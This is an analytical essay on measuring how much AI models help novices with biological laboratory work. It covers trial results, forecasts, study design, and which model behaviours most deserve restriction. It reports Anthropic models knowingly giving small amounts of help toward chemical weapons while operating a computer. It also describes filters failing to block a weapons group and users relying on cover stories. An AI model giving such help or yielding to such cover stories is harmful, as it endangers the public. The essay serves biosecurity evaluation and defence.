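| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong components | 27 |
| Used the right components with the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 33 people used the right components, and only 29 of those also used the right method. Of the 48 who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that would have failed regardless of their manual skill. Choosing the components should have been the part of the task best suited to a language model, because a person could do it entirely at a computer before touching any materials. But the transcripts showed that the models often gave wrong answers.

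Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%. This is an upper estimate of the share of all 60 novices who could do the laboratory work. Those who worked out the right plan, or noticed that a model had given them a wrong one, may well have been more careful than the rest, and careful people probably do better at laboratory work too. The other 31 had unworkable plans, so their results don't show whether they could do the laboratory work. The rate for all 60 would be 20% (12 of 60) if those 31 would all have failed even with a workable plan, and 41% if they were as capable as the 29.

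The same reasoning gives a rough limit on what correct advice could have achieved. If a better model had given all 31 a workable plan and they had then succeeded at the same 41% rate, there would have been about 13 successes on top of the original 12. That total of 25 out of 77 would have doubled the group's success rate at DNA assembly from 16% to 32%. This estimate ignores the 17 people who never requested materials, some of whom a better model might have helped to start.

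The 41% figure could be too low. Some of the 29 may have reached a workable plan too late to finish, in which case neither their manual skill nor their final plan was at fault. The 17 people who failed with a workable plan may also have failed because of bad advice about a later step rather than a lack of manual skill.

"Wrong advice" also covers some mistakes that were partly the learner's fault. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than newer models do. Benchmark questions written by experts don't reveal this weakness, but it affects a novice who leaves out an important fact and gets a wrong answer. The recount covers only the AI group, so it can't show how often people without AI chose the wrong components. The two groups succeeded at about the same rate, which suggests that the models gave very little help with a problem they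 should have made easy.

Many of the novices acted on bad advice without recognising it, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect. But the result also weakens her broader argument that correct instructions would not have helped them. One team member, Nelly Mak, had also worked on SecureBio's essay about tacit knowledge, published about a week earlier, so the team may have welcomed the result. The notebooks are still good evidence, because they record what people used and need less interpretation than the conversations.

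Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poor prompts better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. If so, the bottleneck in this task would shift from planning to hands-on skill. Evidence from the 29 suggests that most of the same people would still have failed with perfect plans.

### A pilot with experts in the room

Beginners did get some human help in an earlier, much smaller study. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience to carry out a common three-day procedure chosen for its safety. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. When someone was stuck, an expert offered help, for instance with wording another question to the model. Anyone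 who failed could try again after brief guidance.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The result favours AI, but ten people are far too few to establish that AI helped. Four of them succeeded at the first attempt. If the model made no difference, randomly splitting the same ten people into two groups would put at least three of those four in the AI group about 26% of the time.

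The pilot is more useful for showing where people failed. Nine of the ten participants passed the first day, and everyone who reached the third day passed it. Most of the failures came on the second day, when three of five people succeeded with AI and one of four without it. This was also the only stage where the model might have made much difference.

After expert guidance and a second attempt, the gap between the groups shrank from two people to one. A little human mentorship may have supplied some of what the internet group had lacked. But the second attempt also gave people practice, and with so few participants, one person's luck could change the result. Because the experts helped both groups, the pilot can't show how either would have done on the second attempt without them.

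Before settling on o1, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see the workbench and speak. It often confidently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, which caused considerable confusion. An expert at the bench would not have made that mistake. Volunteers also found the voice and video distracting and generally went back to reading. This is consistent with the popularity of YouTube among Active Site's participants, because they were watching a skilled person do the work, while the Los Alamos volunteers were listening to a model talk about it. Switching to o1 seemed to stop the references to nonexistent buttons, but its answers were often so long that they slowed people down.

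### The British government's studies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has run studies comparing people with and without access to models. AISI calls such studies slow and expensive, and it has published only brief statements about those done in laboratories. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed.

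The report does not give a success rate for these novices or for a comparison group without AI, so we can't tell how many would have succeeded anyway. Active Site's cell-culture result shows that the number could be large. The link between use and success also may not mean that the model helped, because persistent people probably both ask more questions and succeed more often. Active Site found no clear link between use and success, though its estimates are too imprecise to rule one out.

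AISI found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible plan for one kind of virology work, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group wrote a feasible plan, the AI group's rate would be about 54%. AISI also confirmed in a laboratory that some plans written by models could work, so its graders were probably not just rewarding plausible prose.

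This effect is much larger than any Active Site measured, and the difference between writing a plan and carrying it out may explain most of the gap. But in Active Site's trial, AI help fell short in planning as well as in lab work. The novices never had to submit a plan for marking, and about a third of the AI group worked from a wrong one.

### What forecasters expected

Active Site's result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how many novices in each group would finish all three core tasks. Thirty were biosecurity experts, 17 were virologists, and 30 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

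| Median forecast | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew the work best and overestimated the novices most, much like the former Soviet weapons scientist whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley questioned. The differences between the groups are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists.

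The virologists may have come closest to predicting the relative value of AI. Their two medians imply that AI would increase the number of successes by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that the number would double. Hong and colleagues' combined analysis estimated that AI multiplied successes on the three core tasks by 1.32, though with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists were mainly wrong about what beginners can do unaided. Righetti considers the trial's evidence on this one of its most useful results, because people had disagreed about it so much.

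Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. The forecasters thus treated novices' success in the laboratory as only one of the things that determine the risk.

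They did not expect such an uplift soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030.

The reanalysis suggests that the forecast may be too slow. In 2025, four of the 12 people in the AI group who succeeded at DNA assembly went on to complete all the core tasks. If better advice had raised the 12 to 25, and a third of them had still completed everything, about eight people would have finished. Correcting a single kind of mistake would then have brought the completion rate to 11% of the group, the figure forecast for 2030. The true figure could be lower if the people helped by better advice were weaker at the other tasks, or higher if better models also helped with virus production.

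No published trial seems to have repeated the test with 2026 models. Righetti says the first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while the participants were still working, and the AI group got OpenAI's GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end. He wants such a trial every six months. Most of the cost is fixed, so once the organisers have recruited participants, giving some of them another model is straightforward.

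## How to measure uplift from information and from troubleshooting separately

Repeating Active Site's trial with newer models would show whether AI now helps more novices finish the work, but not which kind of help made the difference. People in its AI group could ask a model to find a procedure, explain a step or work out why an attempt had failed, and no group got only one of these kinds of help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that evaluators measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. To do that, a trial has to give different groups different kinds of help with the same harmless task.

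### Choosing a stand-in task

Researchers can't ask volunteers to attempt the dangerous work itself, so they need a safe proxy task that calls for similar abilities. After their Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues listed five requirements for such a task. It should be safe however badly a beginner does it, hard enough that very few people manage it without AI, similar to work that a plausible attacker would do, divisible into stages, and scorable by an instrument. Grinding a telescope mirror would meet most of these requirements, because it is slow, skilled work in several stages and an optical test measures the quality of the surface. But it resembles laboratory work only loosely, so a trial would also need some routine laboratory tasks.

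A task can also be so hard that nearly everyone fails, and then the groups look alike whatever help they had. Hong and colleagues planned Active Site's trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. They had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but only about 6% of participants finished. The best task is one that few people finish alone and many finish with an excellent teacher, so organisers should pilot it with and without a teacher.

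Researchers also have to show that results on the proxy predict results on other tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests rating tasks on features such as complexity and the expertise they require, then checking whether AI's benefit on one task predicts its benefit on similar ones. The main text sets the standard at explaining more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, but the appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. The first standard is more sensible, though even that can leave most of the variation unexplained. Researchers can run these checks only on harmless tasks, so applying the results to the dangerous task is always an extrapolation.

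### Five kinds of help

Suppose that organisers randomly assign novices to five groups:

| Group | Help available | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Search engines, videos and forums, without AI | Starting point |
| Curated text | The same, plus a short collection of the best instructions, chosen by experts | Knowing which sources to trust |
| Retrieval model | The same, plus a model that can only find and quote passages from the collection | Finding the right passage without knowing the right words |
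| Interactive model | The same, plus a model that can also explain, ask questions and diagnose | Conversation, including advice fitted to a particular failure |
| Human mentor | Internet and curated text, plus an experienced person at the bench instead of a model | What a person does better than the model, less what the model does better |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving every group the same interface apart from the AI itself. Here, both models would use the same chat interface, so that neither group would do better just because its program was more pleasant to use.

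Of these comparisons, the gap between the retrieval model and the interactive model comes closest to measuring the value of troubleshooting, but it also includes other kinds of help. The interactive model can simplify instructions, help with planning and encourage people, and it may supply useful facts that the collection lacks. Organisers can largely deal with this last problem by having a skilled technician complete the task using only the collection before the trial starts.

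The mentor group shows how much any help could achieve in the time available, which Active Site's trial could not show. If people with a mentor did no better than people with a search engine, the trial was probably too short, and a poor result for the model would mean little. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running such trials, and reports that some already give the comparison group access to human experts. Adding a group whose mentors could reply only by chat, without watching the work, would separate the effect of what mentors know from the effect of what they see.

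Vaccaro and colleagues also want every trial to score the AI working alone, to show whether people are contributing anything or just passing on its answers. A chatbot can't do physical work, so a skilled technician could stand in for it by following its instructions exactly. If the technician failed, the advice would be at fault. If the technician succeeded where novices with the same advice failed, the novices would have lacked manual skill or judgement. Rodriguez and colleagues had to reconstruct this distinction from notebooks after Active Site's trial ended.

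### Text and troubleshooting together

The five groups leave open whether troubleshooting is worth more to people who already have good instructions. Answering that takes two more groups, both with a model that discusses only failures that have already happened. One would have the curated text and the other would not. Together with the first two groups in the table, they make a two-by-two comparison. These success rates are invented:

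| | Ordinary internet | Curated text |
|---|---|---|
| No troubleshooting | 2% | 6% |
| Troubleshooting | 10% | 25% |

Text alone adds 4 percentage points to the 2% success rate of people with neither, and troubleshooting alone adds 8. If the gains were additive, people with both would succeed 2 + 4 + 8 = 14% of the time. They succeed 25% of the time, so the other 11 points come from having both. A plausible reason is that good text gives people a plan that can work, which makes troubleshooting more useful. Many of Active Site's participants were trying to carry out a DNA assembly plan that could not have succeeded, even with good advice on technique.

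The 11 points come from having both kinds of help, so they can't be credited to either one alone. Troubleshooting is worth 8 points to someone without the text and 19 to someone with it, while the text is worth 4 points without troubleshooting and 15 with it. A trial that tested troubleshooting only on people without the text would therefore miss more than half of its value to people who have it.

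Whether text and troubleshooting appear to reinforce each other also depends on the scale used. In ratios, text triples the success rate and troubleshooting multiplies it by five, which predicts 2% × 3 × 5 = 30% for people with both, more than the actual 25%. In odds, which most statistical models of yes-or-no results use, the prediction is 25.8%, and a researcher would report almost no interaction. All three calculations are correct, but percentage points are the right measure for estimating how many more people would succeed, and organisers should commit to them before seeing any results.

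Information and troubleshooting are also hard to separate in practice, because a model's explanation of why a step failed usually includes how to do it properly. Organisers could limit the effect on the results by checking the transcripts for instructions about steps that the person had not yet tried.

Another approach varies when people get help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes a trial of written plans, run mainly by researchers at Amazon. One group planned without a model on the first day and revised the plan with one on the second. Another planned only without a model, and a third had a model from the start. The design separates help in creating a plan from help in improving one. But nobody revised a plan without a model, so some of the second-day improvement could have come from the extra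 day's work. Revising a written plan also differs from troubleshooting, which begins after something has failed.

A version for physical work could fix both problems. Everyone would start with the curated text. After a person's first failure, the organisers would randomly decide whether that person got the interactive model. Both groups would have failed at the same kind of task with the same instructions, and both would try again. This would measure how much troubleshooting helps people who need it, using two groups instead of seven, but it couldn't show how troubleshooting and text combine.

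### Outcomes besides finishing

Recovery after a failure is the most direct sign of good troubleshooting, but simply comparing recovery rates would understate the value of better help. People who have better help avoid the simple mistakes, so the failures they do have tend to be harder. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest deliberately including obstacles that are hard to diagnose, such as incomplete supplies or mislabelled samples. If everyone meets the same planted fault at the same stage, the organisers can fairly compare how many people get past it.

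Planted faults also show whether people notice errors. After each stage, before seeing the measurement, participants could say whether they thought it had worked. The organisers would need to count false alarms, because someone who always reports a failure catches every error. Some faults should be obvious to the learner and others visible only to an expert. If mentors beat the model mainly on faults that learners had not noticed, their advantage comes from watching the work, and a model that can see the workbench might remove much of it.

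Finishing times are hard to compare because some people never finish. Leaving them out makes a group look faster than it is when only its quickest members succeed, so it is better to compare the share of everyone in each group who has finished by each date.

Counting the steps people reach takes partial progress into account, but participants in Active Site's trial had to pass cell culture before they could try to produce a virus. The trial therefore couldn't measure what people who failed early could have done later. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend independent stages, which people can attempt even if they failed the one before. Staff would have to give everyone a sound starting point for each stage. Organisers could then see whether AI helps most at the bottleneck or at stages that people usually pass.

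The last outcome is skill that people keep once the help is gone. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, an online mathematics platform, measured this in a school trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils who answered a question wrongly got either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a human or an AI model, and a human checked each of the model's messages before it was sent.

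| Result | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised AI tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake at the next attempt | 65% | 91% | 93% |
| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56% | 61% | 66% |

Conversation beat the written hint by more than 25 points while the problem was fresh, but by only 5 to 10 points on a new topic without help. The AI tutor's lead over human tutors on the new topic is uncertain (the 95% range runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 ahead), and it partly reflects the edits humans made to about a quarter of its messages. Multiple-choice mathematics is also very different from laboratory work. But the trial shows that the size of a benefit can depend greatly on when it is measured. If a test ends while people still have the model, evaluators can't distinguish learners who now understand the work from those who would be stuck again without the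 model.

With this many outcomes, some may look significant by chance. If AI made no difference and a trial tested ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, at least one would look significant about 40% of the time. Organisers should therefore name one main outcome in advance and treat the rest as clues to how the help works.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that AI really doubles the completion rate, from the 6.6% in Active Site's internet group to 13.2%. Researchers usually want at least 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

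n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868] / (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 317

A slightly more exact formula gives 320. Active Site had about 76 people in each group. That would have been enough to detect the large difference its organisers expected, but Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Stricter standards need more people:

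| Standard for detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% | People per group |
|---|---|
| 5% level, testing only for an improvement, 80% power | 250 |
| 5% level, testing for a change in either direction, 80% power | 320 |
| The same with 95% power | 530 |
| 0.5% level, 80% power | 540 |
| 0.5% level, 95% power | 810 |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power because they think overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5% significance level for new claims because false alarms can mislead a young field. In a safety trial, overlooking a dangerous model is the more important concern, and a false alarm is easier to correct with a second trial.

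Vaccaro and colleagues also give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that a trial should be able to detect. Detecting an increase that large would take fewer than 60 people per group, even with 95% power, but a trial of that size would usually miss a doubling. A doubling matters if many people are trying, since only one of them has to succeed. Their preferred measure, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, can also be infinite by chance, though they treat an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has made something newly possible. If 2% of people could succeed unaided, a comparison group of 76 would still contain no successes about 22% of the time.

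Detecting an interaction takes even larger groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says it requires about four times the sample needed for a simple effect, and the invented two-by-two figures give a similar ratio per group. Showing that troubleshooting raises success from 6% to 25% among people with the text takes about 55 people per group. Detecting the interaction, the extra 11 points, takes about 230 in each of the four groups. If the interaction were half as large, it would take about 840 per group.

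Mentorship is also harder to measure because one gifted mentor can improve the results of everyone they teach. If each mentor taught 20 people whose results had a correlation of 0.05, those 20 would provide about as much information as ten independent learners. The mentor group would then need nearly twice as many learners, spread across many mentors.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from difficulties like these that formal significance tests don't make sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should instead record in detail what people do. Detailed records are useful at any sample size, but they can't show whether a small group did better because of the model or because it happened to contain two talented people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, more usefully advises stating plainly what a small trial can and cannot detect.

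Organisers can also choose outcomes that need fewer participants. If 30% of people got past a planted fault without help and 50% did with it, just over 90 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. A sensible first trial would measure recovery from such faults and leave the whole project for a later, larger trial.

### Practice with the model

A trial measures how much a model helps the people who took part. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Another complained that people confuse how much a model helps users today with how much it would help once users had improved over several years.

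Answering both questions requires two groups of users. One group would get the model with a short introduction, like Active Site's four-hour course. The other would first spend several weeks practising with the model on an unrelated task, learning to send photographs, report what they had already tried and question doubtful advice. The comparison groups should spend the same amount of time practising with search engines, so that extra training doesn't give the model's users an advantage. If the practised users did much better than the briefly trained ones, the result from the briefly trained group would understate the risk from a model that will stay in use for years.

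Expectations can also affect results, because participants know whether they are talking to an AI and may try harder or give up sooner. The trial can hide a person's group from the people who score the work, but not from the participant. People in the comparison group can also cheat more easily than in a drug trial, because anyone can open a chatbot at home. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet group admitted to occasional help from AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Practitioners suggested an amnesty at the end of a trial, when participants could admit to cheating without losing their pay.

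### Reading the transcripts

Random assignment shows whether a kind of help works, and transcripts can suggest why. For each failure, a reader could record whether the learner noticed it, whether they described it well enough, whether the model diagnosed it correctly, and whether the learner carried out the remedy. Benchmarks mostly skip these steps. A trial could replace guesses about how often each step succeeds with measured rates, as long as researchers also had notebooks or video to show the failures that learners never mentioned.

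In his post for METR, Luca Righetti asks how a team can get through hundreds of pages to find where a model gave wrong advice. A second model could sort the exchanges first, with experts checking a random sample. At least two people should rate the same exchanges without knowing whether the learner succeeded, because a diagnosis looks better to someone who knows it worked.

### Keeping up with new models

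The models tested in a large trial are out of date by the time the results are published, and they may also change during the trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun refusing more requests partway through their preparations, though its name stayed the same. Developers could give researchers a fixed version for the length of a trial, so that everyone assigned to use the model gets the same one. The results would still be for an old model, but a precise measurement of one version is more useful than an average over several whose effects can't be separated.

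Righetti's first lesson from Active Site is that trials don't fit commercial schedules, because companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The twice-yearly trials he wants would therefore run separately from releases and test whether the quicker benchmarks still predict what people can do. This approach works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once it has published a model for anyone to download. Even when it can, tighter safeguards may come too late if serious harm could happen between trials.

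Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a statistical model to forecast uplift from benchmark scores. This is reasonable in principle, but each trial provides only one result per model and task, so a handful of trials can't show which of several benchmarks predicts uplift, especially for a new model that scores higher than any in the data. Romero-Severson and colleagues make a more practical suggestion, to build new tests from the places where a trial found uplift. Researchers could save the confused messages and poor photographs that novices sent and give them to each new model. This would test, at little expense, how well the model diagnoses problems from a beginner's description, although it could not show what the beginner would do next.

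Righetti's second lesson is that skilled staff, especially people who can run a complicated operation, are scarcer than money. He compares the trial's $1.9 million with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. The comparison is fair for a trial of that size, but dividing Active Site's 153 people among five groups would leave only about 31 in each. Five groups of 320 would take 1,600 people, which would cost about $20 million at the same rate per person. The actual cost would be lower, because much of it is fixed.

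### Protecting participants and the public

A trial with planted faults involves some deception, so participants should agree beforehand that obstacles may appear without warning. No fault should create a hazard, and staff need to monitor safety without giving hints. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a formal ethics review even where the law does not require one, and they recommend keeping payment low enough that it does not pressure people into staying.

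The results could be sensitive, since they may show a would-be attacker which kind of help to look for. Active Site's advisory board considered this before it authorised publication. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep a secure register of trial plans, so that independent reviewers can check the methods without making them public. Even if its methods stay private, a trial should publish its success rates and sample sizes, because outsiders can't judge its findings without them.

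Righetti also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because a reliable filter can take months to develop. Companies should also decide before the trial which results would make them switch the filter on. Otherwise, a company that gets an unwelcome result has a strong incentive to question the trial instead of acting on it.

### Novices, experts and teams

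Some biosecurity writers think that trials with novices measure the wrong thing. Experts know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so they will benefit from better models before beginners do. By the time novices start to succeed, trained people may have had dangerous help for years. Some past attackers also had scientific training. The head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological program had been a doctoral student, and the FBI's main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was a government biodefence researcher.

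Novices far outnumber experts, so as a group they could pose as much risk even if each is much less likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would attempt mass murder. The expected number of attackers would be 300 among 300 million Americans and 0.2 among 200,000 holders of biology doctorates. The two groups would pose the same risk if each expert attacker were 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each novice, for example if an expert's chance were 15% and a novice's were 0.01%.

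This is a good reason to care about novices, but a success rate this low is hard to measure. At 0.01%, a trial would need 10,000 people to see one success on average. The example also treats everyone without a doctorate as a novice. At the yearly rate that Jia and colleagues cited, ten years of American biology graduates would outnumber the example's doctorate holders by more than six to one, and many of those graduates have some laboratory experience.

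Trained people are harder to study because their experience varies so much. One solution is to compare each person with themselves, by having everyone do two tasks of similar difficulty, one with the model and one without, in random order. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.6, testing 40 people this way gives about as precise an estimate as two separate groups of 100 people each. However, people who use the model first may apply what they learned from it to the second task, which would make the model's benefit look smaller.

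Teams are harder still to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that organised groups can pool their skills and equipment, while lone actors remain limited by their own expertise. A trial of teams has to count each team as one participant, so if it needed 320 participants per group and each team had five members, it would need 1,600 people per group. Righetti adds that expert teams are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define, and he wants researchers to start piloting such studies now.

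Biology graduates with a few months of laboratory experience would be the best people to test first. They are easier to recruit than experts, more of them than novices would get far enough to need help diagnosing a failed experiment, and their results would probably change before those of novices. Trials with novices could then run less often, to show how quickly the same help reaches people with no training.

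## Which model behaviours most deserve restriction

Companies have to decide what their models will refuse before anyone runs trials like these. They mostly decide by subject, so a model refuses more questions about virology than about botany. But a model can help with one subject in many ways, and someone who has failed for lack of a mentor gains little from another explanation of the theory, so it makes sense to consider the kind of help as well as the subject.

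### Seven kinds of help

A model can explain general science, retrieve rare facts or assemble information from scattered sources. It can plan a project around what a user has and knows, diagnose why an attempt failed, or coach someone over weeks or months. It can also use tools, for instance to write and run software or control laboratory equipment.

The table lists these behaviours from most to least deserving of restriction in subjects where misuse could kill large numbers of people. The ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement.

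| Behaviour | Adds to public sources | Replaces a mentor | Cost of restriction to legitimate users | How recognisable misuse is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching across many sessions | A great deal | Yes | High, unless the company can verify them | Fairly, as evidence builds up |
| Diagnosing a failed attempt | A great deal if the failure is unusual | Often | High | Barely, from one message |
| Planning for a user's situation | A good deal | Often | Moderate | Fairly, if the plan reveals its goal |
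| Acting through tools | Much in software, less so far in laboratories | Yes, and some of the user's own skill | Moderate | Fairly, because actions leave records |
| Assembling scattered sources | Some | Sometimes | High for researchers | Partly |
| Retrieving rare facts | Usually little | Seldom | Low, if the list is short | Very, for plainly dangerous facts |
| Explaining general science | Very little | No | Very high | Hardly at all |

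Explaining general science is most clearly a low priority for restriction, because textbooks already explain it well, nearly everyone who asks has an ordinary reason, and a weapons builder's questions look like a student's. Assembling sources helps a beginner more, since beginners often can't tell good documents from bad ones, but a single good review article can provide much of the same help.

Interactive help is more worrying than written information mainly because the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and a website can't respond when someone runs into difficulty (Anthropic, *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, 2025). The staff at Stepnogorsk, for example, had extensive instructions but still needed experienced colleagues beside them.

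Diagnosis ranks slightly above planning because it can expose a bad plan after the first failure, whereas even an excellent plan can't anticipate a fault peculiar to one workplace. Planning is a close second because many of Active Site's novices failed because their plan could not have worked, and AISI measured a large benefit from AI in planning. Planning would matter more than diagnosis for a project whose failures take a year to appear.

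Some evidence also counts against ranking either behaviour so high. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and found no benefit from Claude, partly because the participants with only the internet did surprisingly well. If the work is easy enough, nobody needs a mentor, and restricting mentoring achieves little. But the tasks were basic and the sample was tiny.

Coaching most deserves restriction because it combines the other kinds of help and gives a company many chances to interrupt it. Suppose a filter catches only 20% of harmful requests, and the company closes an account the first time it catches one. Someone who needs one answer will get it 80% of the time, but someone who needs 20 will get them all only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). Actual protection would be much weaker, because a filter that misses one request will probably miss similar ones, and people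 who lose an account can open another. Even so, a mediocre filter can do far more against a long project than against a single question.

Tool use is the hardest behaviour to rank. When the work is entirely digital, a model with tools can do the job itself, so the user needs less skill as well as less teaching. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a weapons group in Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers. Laboratory work still needs either trained people or an automated laboratory, whose operator can refuse a customer.

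Safeguards designed for conversation may also work less well when a model acts. *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic found two of its models more susceptible to misuse in some settings where they operated a computer. In some instances, they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that some experts would prefer specialised scientific systems that can't act independently, because autonomy makes a system harder to predict. If automated laboratories become common and accept instructions from anyone's model, tool use will belong at the top of the table.

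### The value of a single fact

Providing rare facts ranks near the bottom partly because a lack of written information did not clearly stop any of the well-documented nuclear programs. But governments ran those programs and had the resources to rediscover what they couldn't look up, which a small group might never manage to do.

The strongest quantitative evidence against the ranking comes from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for GovAI, a research non-profit. It considers individuals and very small groups who might try to cause an epidemic, and defines three AI capabilities that would help them. An "AI Lab Coach" teaches specialised laboratory skills, including detailed procedures and troubleshooting. An "AI Ops Coach" helps to design and carry out an attack. "Virus Discovery" means identifying pathogens that could cause an epidemic, whether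 the model finds new information or spreads existing sensitive information.

Righetti estimates that such attacks currently cause an expected 2,000 deaths a year, an average over many years with no attack and a few terrible ones. The figure rises to 14,000 with both coaches and no new safeguards, and to 50,000 with Virus Discovery as well. By these estimates, dangerous information adds 36,000 expected deaths a year, three times the 12,000 added by the two coaches.

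The estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 3,000 to 984,000 for the last figure. The estimates also add the information after the coaches, so they show its value to people who already have excellent help using it. It would be worth less to someone without that help, just as text and troubleshooting can be worth more together than apart.

Even so, the objection is right about discoveries. A model that identifies a new danger creates information that nobody had, and no company can take it back once it spreads. Requests for such discoveries deserve the strictest restriction, whichever kind of help they involve. For obscure facts that are already published, companies should keep blocking the plainly dangerous ones, because a short list inconveniences few people, but each further addition is likely to prevent less harm and block more ordinary work.

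### Questions that look ordinary

A laboratory step fails the same way whatever the scientist's purpose, so a harmful request for troubleshooting can look exactly like a harmless one. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) calls this a grey zone, where the harm depends on who is asking and why. A filter based only on a request's wording will block some legitimate users and let some dangerous ones through.

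The rarity of misuse makes the problem worse. Suppose a model receives a million requests for laboratory troubleshooting, and ten of them serve a weapons project. A filter that flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones would catch nine of the ten, along with about 10,000 harmless requests. Only about one in 1,100 flagged requests would be harmful, and human reviewers would soon stop expecting to find anything.

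Context helps a good deal in judging a request's purpose. The Yemeni group tested a weapon, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had failed. Any engineer might ask that, but the group's other work would make the question's purpose much clearer. Anthropic reports that its safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and that it banned the accounts after an investigation. By then, the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude. Reviewing a whole project can therefore reveal a purpose that isn't clear from a single message, but it may do so too late.

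A filter can also be useful when it fails to block someone, because users who expect a refusal need a cover story, and its false details can lead the model to misdiagnose their technical problem. A cover story doesn't make factual answers less accurate. It also has little effect on a diagnosis when the real and invented projects are technically the same, as they often are in biology.

### Users who are already skilled

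Trained scientists need less coaching than beginners, so restricting coaching might miss the people most able to do harm. The September 2026 report includes five relevant biology cases. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

| Work | Help sought or received | Effect of the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a virus new or stronger properties, planned for a military institute | Help with a grant application, and later with editing research documents | Blocked the grant requests |
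| Similar research on another virus | Data analysis, study design and writing over several weeks | Confined the work to the company's weakest models |
| How some viruses disable immune defences | A complete grant application, in about an hour | Did not block it |
| A collection of venom compounds and software for designing new ones | Development of both, with medicine as the stated aim | Largely did not apply |
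| Redesigning toxins for a national research program | Computational research and progress reports | Largely did not apply |

The scientists in these accounts mostly wanted help with planning, analysis and writing, and none of the accounts describes a beginner being talked through laboratory work. For users like these scientists, help with planning probably deserves more restriction than help with diagnosis, at least when the work could create something new. But the second case lasted for thousands of messages and included advice that a senior colleague often gives, such as how to interpret experiments and which to do first. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the models had provided mainly clerical help.

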